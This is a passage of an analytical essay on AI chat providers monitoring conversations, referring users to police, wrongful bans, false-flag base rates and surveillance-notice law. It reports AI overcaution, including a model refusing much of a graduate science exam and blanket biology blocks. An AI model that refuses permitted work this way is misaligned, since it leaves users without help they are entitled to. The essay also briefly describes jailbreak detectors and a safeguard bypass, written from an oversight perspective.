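OpenAI thus made more referrals in three months than it received demands for content in the previous six. The comparison is inexact because the periods differ and one demand can cover several accounts. But even excluding the child-abuse reports, OpenAI may now report more users to the police than the police identify and pursue by demanding their conversations.

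### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT account whose owner had used it for conversations about gun violence. The company's systems had detected the conversations and its staff had reviewed them, but it did not tell the police. In February 2026, the owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada.

OpenAI said it hadn't alerted the police because it had found no credible and imminent plan. On 26 February it wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, that it had already made its referral criteria more flexible. Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Futurism also noted that OpenAI's post about violence, published a few days after the apology, didn't mention Tumbler Ridge.

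OpenAI's monitoring had found the right account, and the dispute is about the threshold for referring a user to the police. A report in June might have led the police to the account's owner eight months before the attack, or it might have achieved nothing, since OpenAI had no evidence of a planned attack to give them.

OpenAI has since changed its published criterion. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In April 2026 it wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and that such a risk can exist even if the user never specifies the target, means and timing.

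A more flexible criterion should catch more people who are planning an attack, but it will probably also catch more people who would never have hurt anyone. Cheon and colleagues worry that it moves referral towards prediction, so that companies report users to the police for what they might do. The novelist's villain has a weapon and a stadium but no date. A strict rule might have kept her chapter from the police because the date was missing, whereas under the flexible rule the novelist depends on a reviewer recognising that the chapter is fiction.

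Cheon and colleagues would normally limit referrals to imminent risks with an identifiable target. They allow an exception if the conversation shows concrete preparation, such as buying a weapon or scouting a location, and a human has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. The company would have to publish the terms of the exception beforehand. For less serious concerns, they suggest warnings, account restrictions and pointers to counselling. The compromise is sensible, but it might not have helped in Tumbler Ridge. If OpenAI was right that the conversations contained no credible plan, they may not have shown concrete preparation either.

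### The Florida arrest

*‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic reported a user. According to the arrest report, a woman in Florida told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, and a human review team read them and contacted law enforcement.

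Deputies detained the woman at her home without incident. By 30 September she faced a felony charge under a Florida law on written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, according to International Business Times UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). The court appointed a public defender and scheduled her arraignment, when she would answer the charge, for 2 November. According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary".

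Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, counted this as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. Anthropic had not commented publicly by early October, so its policies are the closest available explanation. Its privacy policy allows it to share data with law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This is broader than the criterion in OpenAI's April post because it includes harm to property.

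This referral would be hard to call careless, because the messages named a target and a weapon. But a company can be right to report a conversation that turns out not to be a crime. Cheon and colleagues note that some threat laws apply only if the threat reached another person or another person could have seen it. Under such a law, a prosecutor might argue that a message to Claude qualifies because Anthropic's staff could read it. On that argument, the company's monitoring would help make the message an offence as well as provide the evidence for it.

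Cheon and colleagues propose requiring a court's approval before a conversation the company has reported can be used to punish the user for the conversation itself. They take the idea from a US rule that restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients. Police could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules.

### What six companies tell their users

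Cheon and colleagues also examined what companies disclose about referrals in advance. In October 2026 they collected public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and analysed 27 of them, including privacy policies, terms of use and safety notices. They assumed that a company should use a conversation only to answer the user unless it can justify doing something else. From US rules on medical confidentiality, psychotherapy and private messages, they then developed eight criteria for a justified referral:

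- the risk is to life or physical safety
- harm is imminent
- the person, place or group at risk is identifiable
- a human decides, on the basis of facts in the conversation and factors published in advance
- the report goes to a suitable recipient
- the company hands over only the necessary information
- the state separately controls any use of the conversation for punishment
- users get notice of the rules beforehand and of the referral afterwards

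The seventh criterion applies to governments, so the study didn't use it to judge the companies. Three of the study's authors each made 48 judgements independently, eight for each company. All three agreed on 40 in the first round and on 41 after reconsidering seven, and the majority decided the rest. Their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, though other researchers might have chosen different guidelines.

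OpenAI did best because it alone limited referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety, and it alone stated that humans review a case before a referral. The public learned about Anthropic's human review team from an arrest report. No company required an identifiable target or listed the specific facts that lead to a referral.

Even OpenAI's limits are uncertain. Its US privacy policy, updated in September 2026, still lets it share personal data with governments to protect its rights or property, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its terms. OpenAI doesn't say whether this or the narrower April post takes precedence. Cheon and colleagues gave precedence to the document that deals specifically with referrals. If the privacy policy governs instead, OpenAI has not narrowed its referrals.

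All three evaluators agreed that none of the six companies said it tells users after referring them to the authorities. All except xAI promise, with exceptions, to notify users when a government requests their data. If an emergency delays that notice, Google and Meta promise to send it later. The published policies therefore give users more assurance of notice when the police suspect them first than when the company does. The study covers only public documents, and a company could be telling some referred users without having promised to.

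Cheon and colleagues want companies to tell users about a referral once the danger has passed, but they class this notice as "recommended", meaning that a referral can be justified without it. They do so because none of the rules they used as models requires a provider to volunteer such a notice, and because a notice sent while the risk continues could defeat the purpose of the referral. Their detailed proposal would let a company delay or omit the notice if it would obstruct an investigation, increase the danger or breach legal confidentiality, but the company would have to record why.

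Neither reason is very convincing. The danger of tipping somebody off justifies delaying notice, which their proposal already allows. They also treat human review and published decision factors as "required", although none of the model rules demands those either. They justify these requirements by arguing that a referral can have consequences that are hard to reverse, such as arrest, and that users must be able to contest the judgment. Both arguments apply equally well to later notice, since a user can't contest a referral without knowing about it.

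There is also a weaker alternative, based on one of the model rules. US health privacy law lets patients ask for a list of certain disclosures of their records, including those made to avert a serious threat. A similar right would help chatbot users who are suspicious enough to ask, but the novelist probably wouldn't think to ask.

### Over 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI wrote in its post *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" and that these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

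According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many reports concerned threats to specific people, or how many arrests or charges followed. It also gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no total of users or conversations to compare with the 200. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot check the number.

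Without an earlier figure, nobody can tell how much the more flexible criteria increased referrals after Tumbler Ridge. The number of mistaken referrals is also missing, and the number of arrests would be a poor substitute. The police may arrest someone who was never dangerous, or talk to someone who was and leave without making an arrest. If no attack follows a visit, either the visit prevented one or there was never going to be one. To estimate its errors, OpenAI would need someone to compare a sample of referrals with its own criterion and with what the police later found.

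OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It says the report will include "relevant data" but hasn't committed to publishing outcomes, errors or a breakdown by country.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

A company may also contact people other than the police. OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if its systems and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. It sends the alert by email, text message or push notification, and includes only the information parents need to keep the teenager safe. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has also told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. OpenAI is preparing another alert for when it temporarily pauses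 a teenager's account because of repeated talk about violence.

Meta alerts parents when a teenager appears to refer to self-harm in a conversation with its AI. For now, a person checks every flagged chat before an alert is sent. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta will "err on the side of caution" and send the alert, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer teenagers at risk.

Since May 2026, OpenAI has let adults who use ChatGPT name a trusted contact. If OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and leave the conversation out of any message they send. Because the user knows about the possible message and who would receive it, a user who was only quoting a song lyric can call the contact and explain.

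OpenAI could not simply copy this for police referrals, because a warning could help someone who is about to attack. But the trusted contact feature shows that a company can explain to users who reviews a case, what the recipient will see and when the user will hear about it. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and Cheon and colleagues found no later sign that this had changed. The other five companies' documents don't rule out such referrals.

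### After a mistaken referral

OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, one of them about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. According to Rijo, who relies on a Kyrgyz news site's summary of a BBC report, Brazilian police accused the man of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave the information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before the authorities released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and forbade him to approach his son.

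His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The allegation is grave, and nothing in Rijo's account shows that the referral was a mistake. But the lawyer's objection would matter in any disputed case, because a sentence about killing someone reads differently if the chatbot has just asked for the next scene of a thriller. Cheon and colleagues want companies to send the police only the relevant excerpts and let them obtain more through legal process. This protects the user's privacy but can remove context that would clear them. An accused person also needs a way to get the whole conversation, particularly if the company has closed the account.

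A wrongly referred person may face perhaps one awkward conversation at the front door, or a search, an arrest, a legal bill or weeks in custody before anyone establishes that the company misread a joke, a story or something written in anger. Cheon and colleagues cite warnings in earlier research that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to confrontations with police and unnecessary involuntary hospitalisation.

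If OpenAI banned the novelist and reported her, she could appeal the ban. But OpenAI's April post doesn't mention appeals against police referrals, or telling the police if a reviewer later decides the company was wrong. She could therefore get her account back while a police file still described her as a possible attacker. By then the FBI might have passed the report to another country's authorities, as it did in the Brazilian case, so a correction would have to reach every agency that held a copy.

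She might not know that there was anything to correct. If officers came to question her, she could at least ask why. But if they checked her name, decided she was harmless and closed the case without contacting her, she might never learn that OpenAI had reported her.

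## How often flags are wrong, and what appeals can show

The number of people in the novelist's position depends on how often flags are wrong. AI companies publish a few relevant figures, but most are easy to misread.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider scans a million conversations and 100 of them break its rules. Its classifier catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Despite these low error rates, it would flag about 1,000 conversations wrongly and 95 correctly, so under 9% of its flags would be correct.

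| Invented example | Break the rules | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,000 | 1,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 998,900 | 998,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Harmless conversations outnumber those that break the rules by about 10,000 to one, so a classifier that flags more than about 0.01% of the harmless ones produces more false flags than there are cases of real misuse. This is the base-rate problem, where the base rate is the share of conversations that break the rules. If *p* is the base rate, *c* the share of real misuse that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless conversations it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

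The result depends heavily on *p*. If 10,000 of the million conversations broke the rules, the same classifier would make 9,500 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, so about 91% would be correct. Attack planning is presumably very rare and spam fairly common, so a company's violence flags could be mostly wrong even if its spam flags are mostly right.

Researchers usually use "false-positive rate" to mean *f*, which is 0.1% in the example. That rate doesn't show the share of flags that are wrong, which is 91% and would matter more to a flagged user.

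Human review greatly increases the share of flags that are correct. Suppose reviewers dismiss 95% of the wrong flags and confirm 90% of the correct ones. They would confirm about 50 wrong flags and 86 correct ones, so 63% of the confirmed flags would be correct, up from 9% before review. But more than a third of the people with confirmed flags would still have done nothing wrong. If the reviewers dismissed 99% of the wrong flags, about 90% of the confirmed ones would be correct. In both cases, they would have to read about 1,000 harmless conversations.

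Review helps only if the reviewer notices something the classifier missed. Microsoft has a second model do most of the reviewing by default, and if both models misclassify fiction as planning, the second adds little. Review also comes too late to prevent some measures, such as Anthropic's longer storage of flagged text, which starts with the automated flag.

### Rates that companies and researchers have measured

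In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often one of their systems flags real traffic. Its classifiers look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, they ran the system in "shadow" mode on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which normally means scoring real requests without blocking them. A first check that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate second check, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. An earlier system had flagged 0.38%.

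The 0.05% includes correct flags, so it is an upper limit on the share of queries wrongly flagged, not the actual share. The system wrongly flagged at most 500 queries in a million, but nearly all of its flags could still be wrong. If 10 queries in a million were real attempts to get help with such a weapon, at least 490 of the 500 flags would be mistakes.

Error rates measured on test data can understate how often a detector flags harmless prompts in real use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied four detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a language model's internal activity. They used a curated collection of instructions to set each detector's threshold so that it should flag 5% of harmless prompts, then tried the detectors on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 12% and 27% of these, depending on the model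 it was guarding.

This happened because the threshold was set at the score that 95% of the curated prompts stayed below, and a larger share of real users' prompts scored above it. Setting the thresholds on real prompts instead controlled false positives better, but some detectors then missed most attacks of certain kinds. These are research tools tested on small open models, and no company could tolerate flagging 5% of harmless prompts on a commercial chatbot, so the percentages don't apply to ChatGPT or Claude. But their monitoring could also wrongly flag more real prompts than expected. If *f* in the invented example turned out to be 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the classifier would make 5,000 wrong flags, and under 2% of its flags would be correct.

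Companies sometimes accept wrong flags on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

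Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and in August it retrained the classifier to let more harmless ones through. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. If the new classifier catches nearly everything Anthropic still wants to block, then roughly 85 in 100 of the earlier switches affected requests that Anthropic is now content for Fable to answer. Those switches were false positives if the rule was to block only dangerous biology, but not if it was to block all biology. Anthropic counts harmless requests caught in the safety margin as false positives.

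Users in the affected subjects bear most of these errors. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, in which Opus 4.8 answered whenever Fable 5 refused. When Vals counted the refusals as failures, Fable's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The lost points came from questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly, so Fable must have refused at least 37% of an ordinary science exam. An average across all users would almost completely hide such a high refusal rate in one subject.

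The same concentration affects how many people get wrongly flagged. If wrong flags fell at random on 0.1% of harmless conversations, a user who had 1,000 conversations in a year would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. In practice, they would fall mostly on people like the novelist and the network security tester, so fewer people would get a wrong flag, but those people would get many. Repeated wrong flags matter if the provider counts past flags when it decides what to do next.

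Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. This comparison doesn't include a rate for any of the three models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes error rates, but OpenAI built the tests from deliberately difficult conversations and warns that the rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI also ran the tests without the safeguards that surround the model in use, so the rates measure how the model answers, not how accurately OpenAI's monitoring flags users.

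The European Commission says that services must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI's report for 2024 has a heading for "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error", but gives no error rate under it. The company writes that internal experts regularly review its moderators' work, and that a new version of its moderation model scored 42% better on an internal test. Without the old score or the threshold OpenAI uses, readers can't tell how much this improvement affects users.

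The later EU reports also need careful reading. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company counts warnings under "Suspension" in its data tables, so the suspension total overstates how many people lost access. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the act.

### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

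Anthropic has published total bans, appeals and successful appeals for four six-month periods. The series starts with *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages below are calculated from these totals, which are rounded. The *overturn rate* is the share of appeals in which Anthropic reversed the ban.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of bans appealed | Overturn rate | Share of bans reversed |
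|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold. The overturn rate therefore tripled, although banned users were no more likely to appeal than before.

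Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, perhaps because it was banning so many more accounts. Its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. Or it may have issued a larger share of bans on grounds that users can easily disprove, such as living in an unsupported country. The published totals fit all three explanations, so a rising overturn rate could mean that bans became less accurate or that the appeals process improved.

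The periods aren't fully comparable either. In 2024 and the first half of 2025, Anthropic described bans only for breaches of its Usage Policy. From the second half of 2025, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy. The added grounds can't by themselves explain the jump in 2026, because the stated grounds were the same in the last two periods. An appeal may also fall in a later half-year than the ban it disputes, which matters more when totals are growing this quickly.

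### Why these figures don't give an error rate

Anthropic reversed 0.37% of all its bans and 10.6% of the bans that users appealed, but neither figure reliably shows how often its bans are wrong. The first counts all 11 million banned users who did not appeal as correctly banned. The second covers only people who appealed, and they are almost certainly not a random sample of everyone who was banned.

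A user who has done nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than a spammer, which pushes the overturn rate above the true error rate. But plenty of wrongly banned people won't appeal. Someone who used a free account twice a month may just switch to another chatbot, and others may assume that nobody reads appeals. Some people who broke the rules will also appeal, because they have nothing to lose and want the account back.

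About 11 million bans were not appealed. If a share *q* of those were wrong, and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, the number of wrongful bans was 42,000 + 11,002,000*q*. The table shows this total for several values of *q*, and its last column gives the share of wrongly banned users who would have appealed in each case.

| Assumed error rate among bans with no appeal | Implied wrongful bans | Share of all bans | Share of wrongly banned users who appealed |
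|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42,000 | 0.37% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 53,000 | 0.46% | 79% |
| 1% | 152,000 | 1.3% | 28% |
| 5% | 592,000 | 5.2% | 7% |
| 10.6%, as among appeals | 1.2 million | 10.6% | 3.5% |

The highest estimate is almost 29 times the lowest. Both look implausible, because the first row assumes that every wrongly banned person appealed, and the last assumes that they were no more likely to appeal than other banned people. The true number is likely somewhere in between, but we can't tell from the published figures whether it is 50,000 wrongful bans or half a million.

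Anthropic will also have decided some appeals wrongly. If it wrongly refused one in ten of the 356,000 appeals that did not end in a reversal, the number of wrongful bans in every row would rise by about 36,000, nearly doubling the total in the first row.

Anthropic also doesn't break the 11.4 million bans down by reason. One person can open thousands of accounts to send spam or resell access, and won't appeal thousands of bans. Suppose 10 million of the bans were of this kind (another invented number) and nobody appealed any of them. All 398,000 appeals would then have come from the other 1.4 million accounts, which means 28% of those users appealed and Anthropic reversed 3% of their bans. For an ordinary user, the chance that a ban was a mistake would be at least eight times the headline figure, and Anthropic's published numbers would be the same.

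The totals also leave out measures short of a ban. They can't include the novelist's stored flag or stricter filter, because she has no decision to appeal. Similarly, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of requests that could serve good or bad purposes when they come from users flagged as potentially high risk. If a company moved from bans to measures like these, it would receive fewer appeals even if its classifier was wrong just as often.

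OpenAI's figures allow even less of this arithmetic. The headline numbers on OpenAI's transparency page don't include total bans or appeals.

### Wrongful bans that users have reported

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI banned a security researcher who goes by log4j. He had been using Codex to reverse engineer Samsung televisions, which means working out how their software functions without the original code. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reports that OpenAI gave "cyber abuse" as the reason. Koebler also found other users who said OpenAI had warned them or restricted their accounts after they asked Codex to reverse engineer hardware or their own code.

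Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that blocks on reverse engineering with Codex were "mostly accidental", that the boundary was difficult to draw and that OpenAI does not prohibit such work. By this account, most of the blocks were false positives.

The ban lasted 11 days, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. On 3 November the researcher posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised, said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored access. The email didn't mention reverse engineering or explain what had gone wrong. The evidence for the reinstatement is the researcher's own screenshot, though it fits what Gogineni had already said in public.

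It isn't clear whether an ordinary appeal would have had the same result. The researcher had an audience, and the ban had become a public argument about AI companies by the time OpenAI reversed it. A less prominent user with the same flag might still be locked out. The error probably wasn't limited to one account, since a classifier that flags one person's television project as an attack will tend to flag similar projects.

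A larger set of complaints followed in early November, but the evidence for it is much weaker. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) collected social media posts from people who said their ChatGPT accounts had disappeared, in some cases without an email. Many of the accounts had reportedly been shared or used to resell access, which OpenAI may well have had good reason to stop. Some users denied doing either. OpenAI had not commented publicly on the closures when the article appeared, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) called the reports unverified.

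These posts can't show how many of the closures were mistakes, or whether there was a coordinated wave. But if some users got no email, that would have affected the appeal figures. 机器之心 notes that OpenAI's usual route to an appeal is a link in the ban email, so these users would have had to find the appeal form on their own.

### Checking a random sample

A better way to estimate the error rate is to have someone independent of the monitoring team check a random sample of all flags. The checker reads the conversation behind each flag and decides whether it met the company's criterion. If 50 out of 1,000 did not, an estimated 5% of all flags are wrong.

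Because chance affects which flags end up in the sample, the estimate has a margin of error, usually calculated as 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. The margin is practically the same whether the company made 100,000 flags or 100 million. The checker would need to sample four times as many flags to halve it.

This avoids the main weakness of appeals, because the checker chooses the cases and the user doesn't have to know about the flag. It works for stored flags and stricter filters as well as bans. Companies already have some of what this requires. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 report that human raters periodically check the output of its automated systems for accuracy, so it could presumably publish what they find.

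Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August. Such services must have a yearly external audit of their compliance with the Digital Services Act, according to KPMG. Auditors could sample flags, but they might check only whether the company has the right procedures.

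It would be better to sample each type of flag (such as violence, cybersecurity and biology) and each consequence separately than to draw a single sample from all flags. If 10 million of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were bulk accounts, about 877 of 1,000 randomly chosen bans would be too, and the estimate for everyone else would rest on the other 123. Police referrals are few enough that someone could check every one.

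Even a well-designed sample can't reliably find misuse that the classifier failed to flag. In the invented example, only 5 of 998,905 unflagged conversations break the rules, so a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none. Companies have to look for those failures in other ways, such as by attacking their own systems.

The checker also sees the same text as the classifier, and may repeat its mistake if the text doesn't show what the user intended. The margin of error doesn't account for these repeated mistakes. Having two people judge each flag separately would reveal the cases where they disagree, but not those where both are wrong. For some flags, the only way to find out whether the flag was wrong is to ask the user. Older flags may be impossible to check if the company kept the score but deleted the text.

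A flag can also correctly apply a bad rule. If the rule is "block almost all biology", a reviewer who checks flags against it will approve a flag on a nurse's question about lab results. Someone would have to judge the rule itself separately.

Checking a sample also does very little for the people outside it. If 50 of the 1,000 sampled flags were wrong, the company could delete those 50, possibly including the novelist's. But if it had made a million flags, about 49,950 other wrong ones would remain on its records, and neither the company nor the users would know which ones they were.

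## Telling people after secret surveillance has ended

Surveillance law uses *after-the-fact notification*, which means telling a person that they were secretly monitored once this would no longer defeat the purpose of the monitoring. It reaches people individually, which checking a sample of flags can't do. The authorities can keep the monitoring secret for as long as they need to, and the person can still object, though late.

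### From the end of a wiretap to a courtroom

Germany has detailed rules for telling people afterward in its G 10 Act, which lets the intelligence services secretly open letters and intercept calls and messages. The act is named after Article 10 of the German constitution, which protects private communications. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung des Brief-, Post- und Fernmeldegeheimnisses* (2024), a report to parliament by its intelligence oversight panel, explains how the rules work.

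Suppose a German service had tapped the novelist's phone because an informer mistook her plot for a real plan. The order would last at most three months, but the service could have it renewed repeatedly while the legal conditions still held. Once the tapping stopped, the service would tell her by default. It could delay for as long as it couldn't rule out that telling her would endanger the purpose of the surveillance, or for as long as it foresaw that telling her would cause wider harm to the country.

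If she still hadn't been told after twelve months, any further delay would need the consent of the G 10 Commission, an independent body that also approves the surveillance itself. The Commission would decide how long that delay lasts. It could also agree never to tell her, but only if it unanimously found that a reason for secrecy still existed five years after the surveillance ended and would almost certainly persist.

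Until the target of the surveillance got the notice, she could complain to the Commission but not go to court. Afterwards she could ask a court to declare the surveillance unlawful, award damages or order the records destroyed. If these claims failed, she could turn to the Federal Constitutional Court.

Under these rules, notice can be postponed as long as nobody can rule out a danger, whereas the Commission needs near certainty to decide that a person will never be told. The Commission therefore can't lightly end someone's right to know, but a case can stay postponed for a long time without meeting the stricter test.

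### Why notice matters to the European Court of Human Rights

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, and Article 13 promises an effective remedy to people whose Convention rights have been violated. In *Case of Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), a prosecutor, a judge and three lawyers argued before the European Court of Human Rights that Germany's G 10 Act breached both articles. They accepted that the state needed to tap phones in secret, but objected that it didn't have to tell everyone whose phone it had tapped afterwards, so some people would never be able to go to court.

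The original 1968 Act banned notice altogether. In 1970, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the ban for cases where telling people would do no harm. By the time the case reached Strasbourg, the German authorities had to inform people as soon as they safely could.

The Strasbourg judges agreed that people have little chance of using the courts if they don't know about the surveillance, but refused to require notice in every case. A threat can last for years or decades after a wiretap ends, and a letter to a former target might alert the people who still pose that threat. Notice might also reveal how an intelligence service works or who its agents are.

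Article 13 remained a problem, since a remedy is hardly effective if nobody knows to use it. The Court reasoned that it couldn't accept secrecy under one article and use another to abolish it. It therefore required only a remedy "as effective as can be" under a system of secret surveillance, and found that German law provided one. A delegate of the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases, had proposed a general right to learn of any secret measure within a reasonable time. The Court didn't decide whether such a right existed.

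The judges' reasoning is weak where they wrote that surveillance is effective because people are not told about it afterwards. Secrecy is essential while the service is listening, but its value after that depends on the case. It may be vital if the target belongs to a spy ring that is still active, or pointless if the service tapped the wrong number. The German government's practice reflected this difference, since it told the Court that it notified people it had monitored by mistake, for example because of a mixed-up phone number.

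The European Court of Human Rights returned to the question of notice in *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006). The case concerned strategic monitoring, in which Germany's foreign intelligence service searches international communications for chosen terms. The applicants complained that the authorities could withhold notice to avert dangers that were very unlikely to materialise. The Court rejected this complaint but stated the duty to notify more generally than before. In *Klass*, it had noted that German law required notice once it was safe to give. In *Weber*, it wrote that the people concerned "should" be informed at that point, without tying this to German law.

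It also approved of a rule that stopped the service from deleting its records to avoid notifying people. If the service destroyed the data within three months, it could choose never to notify them only if it hadn't used the data first.

### Countries that told nobody, or almost nobody

In 2007, the European Court of Human Rights decided a case against Bulgaria brought by a human rights association and a man named Ekimdzhiev. Bulgarian law did not require the authorities to tell people at any stage that they had been under surveillance. The Court found this incompatible with the Convention because, as it later recalled in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the lack of notice made remedies "theoretical and illusory rather than practical and effective". But it accepted the United Kingdom's lack of a notice duty because anyone who suspected interception could take their case to a special tribunal.

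Russia also never told people that their communications had been intercepted. In *Zakharov*, the European Court of Human Rights observed that someone would probably learn of an interception only if prosecutors used it as evidence against them or somebody leaked it. Zakharov conceded that secrecy was acceptable before and during an interception, and objected only to the lack of notice afterwards. Russian courts had dismissed his complaint because he couldn't prove that anyone had intercepted his calls. The European Court called that burden of proof "virtually impossible to satisfy" without notice or some access to documents about the interception.

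Under these judgments, notice is essential where people need it to start a case, and less important where they have a remedy that works without it. The Court was strict with Bulgaria and Russia because their laws gave people neither notice nor such a remedy.

Bulgaria later introduced notice, but only for people it had monitored unlawfully. In *Case of Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), the Court found further violations of Article 8 and identified the narrowness of this rule as one of the defects. Taylor (2022) quotes the Court's conclusion that, despite significant improvement, the Bulgarian laws "still fall short of the minimum safeguards".

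A rule like Bulgaria's lets an official decide whether a person was wronged, which is the question that person would want to dispute. *Case of Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026) illustrates the problem. In 2021 a Bulgarian minister said publicly that several agencies had been intercepting the communications of many politicians and activists. Krasimir Kanev, who chaired a human rights association, asked the National Bureau, which oversees such surveillance, whether he had been a target.

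The Bureau wrote to the five authorities that had the power to carry out secret surveillance. Three said they had not monitored Kanev, and the other two sent classified replies. The Bureau then told him that it had found no sign of unlawful surveillance against him. He couldn't tell from this whether the agencies had never monitored him or had done so in a way the Bureau considered lawful. If they had monitored him, he had no chance to explain why their suspicion was wrong.

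Kanev also asked Bulgaria's State Agency for National Security what information it held on him, and the agency refused to answer. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 over that refusal, because Bulgaria lacked effective safeguards against arbitrary or unlawful use of the agency's data.

### The EU court makes notice a duty

The Court of Justice of the European Union, a separate court in Luxembourg, went further in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016). The joined cases concerned Swedish and British laws that required telecoms companies to keep records of whom their customers contacted, when and from where. The court held that authorities who obtain such records must notify the people affected as soon as doing so can no longer jeopardise the investigation, reasoning that people need the notice to use their right to a legal remedy.

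The Strasbourg court treats notice as one safeguard among several, so a strong tribunal can make up for a lack of notice. In *Tele2*, the EU Court of Justice made notice a separate obligation. The difference may be smaller in practice, because both courts let authorities delay notice while it would still do harm, and an investigation can stay open for years.

Private companies held the records in *Tele2*, but the court required the authorities that obtained them to notify the people affected. The ruling therefore doesn't require a company to tell users about monitoring it carries out for its own purposes.

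### A 90-day deadline in the United States

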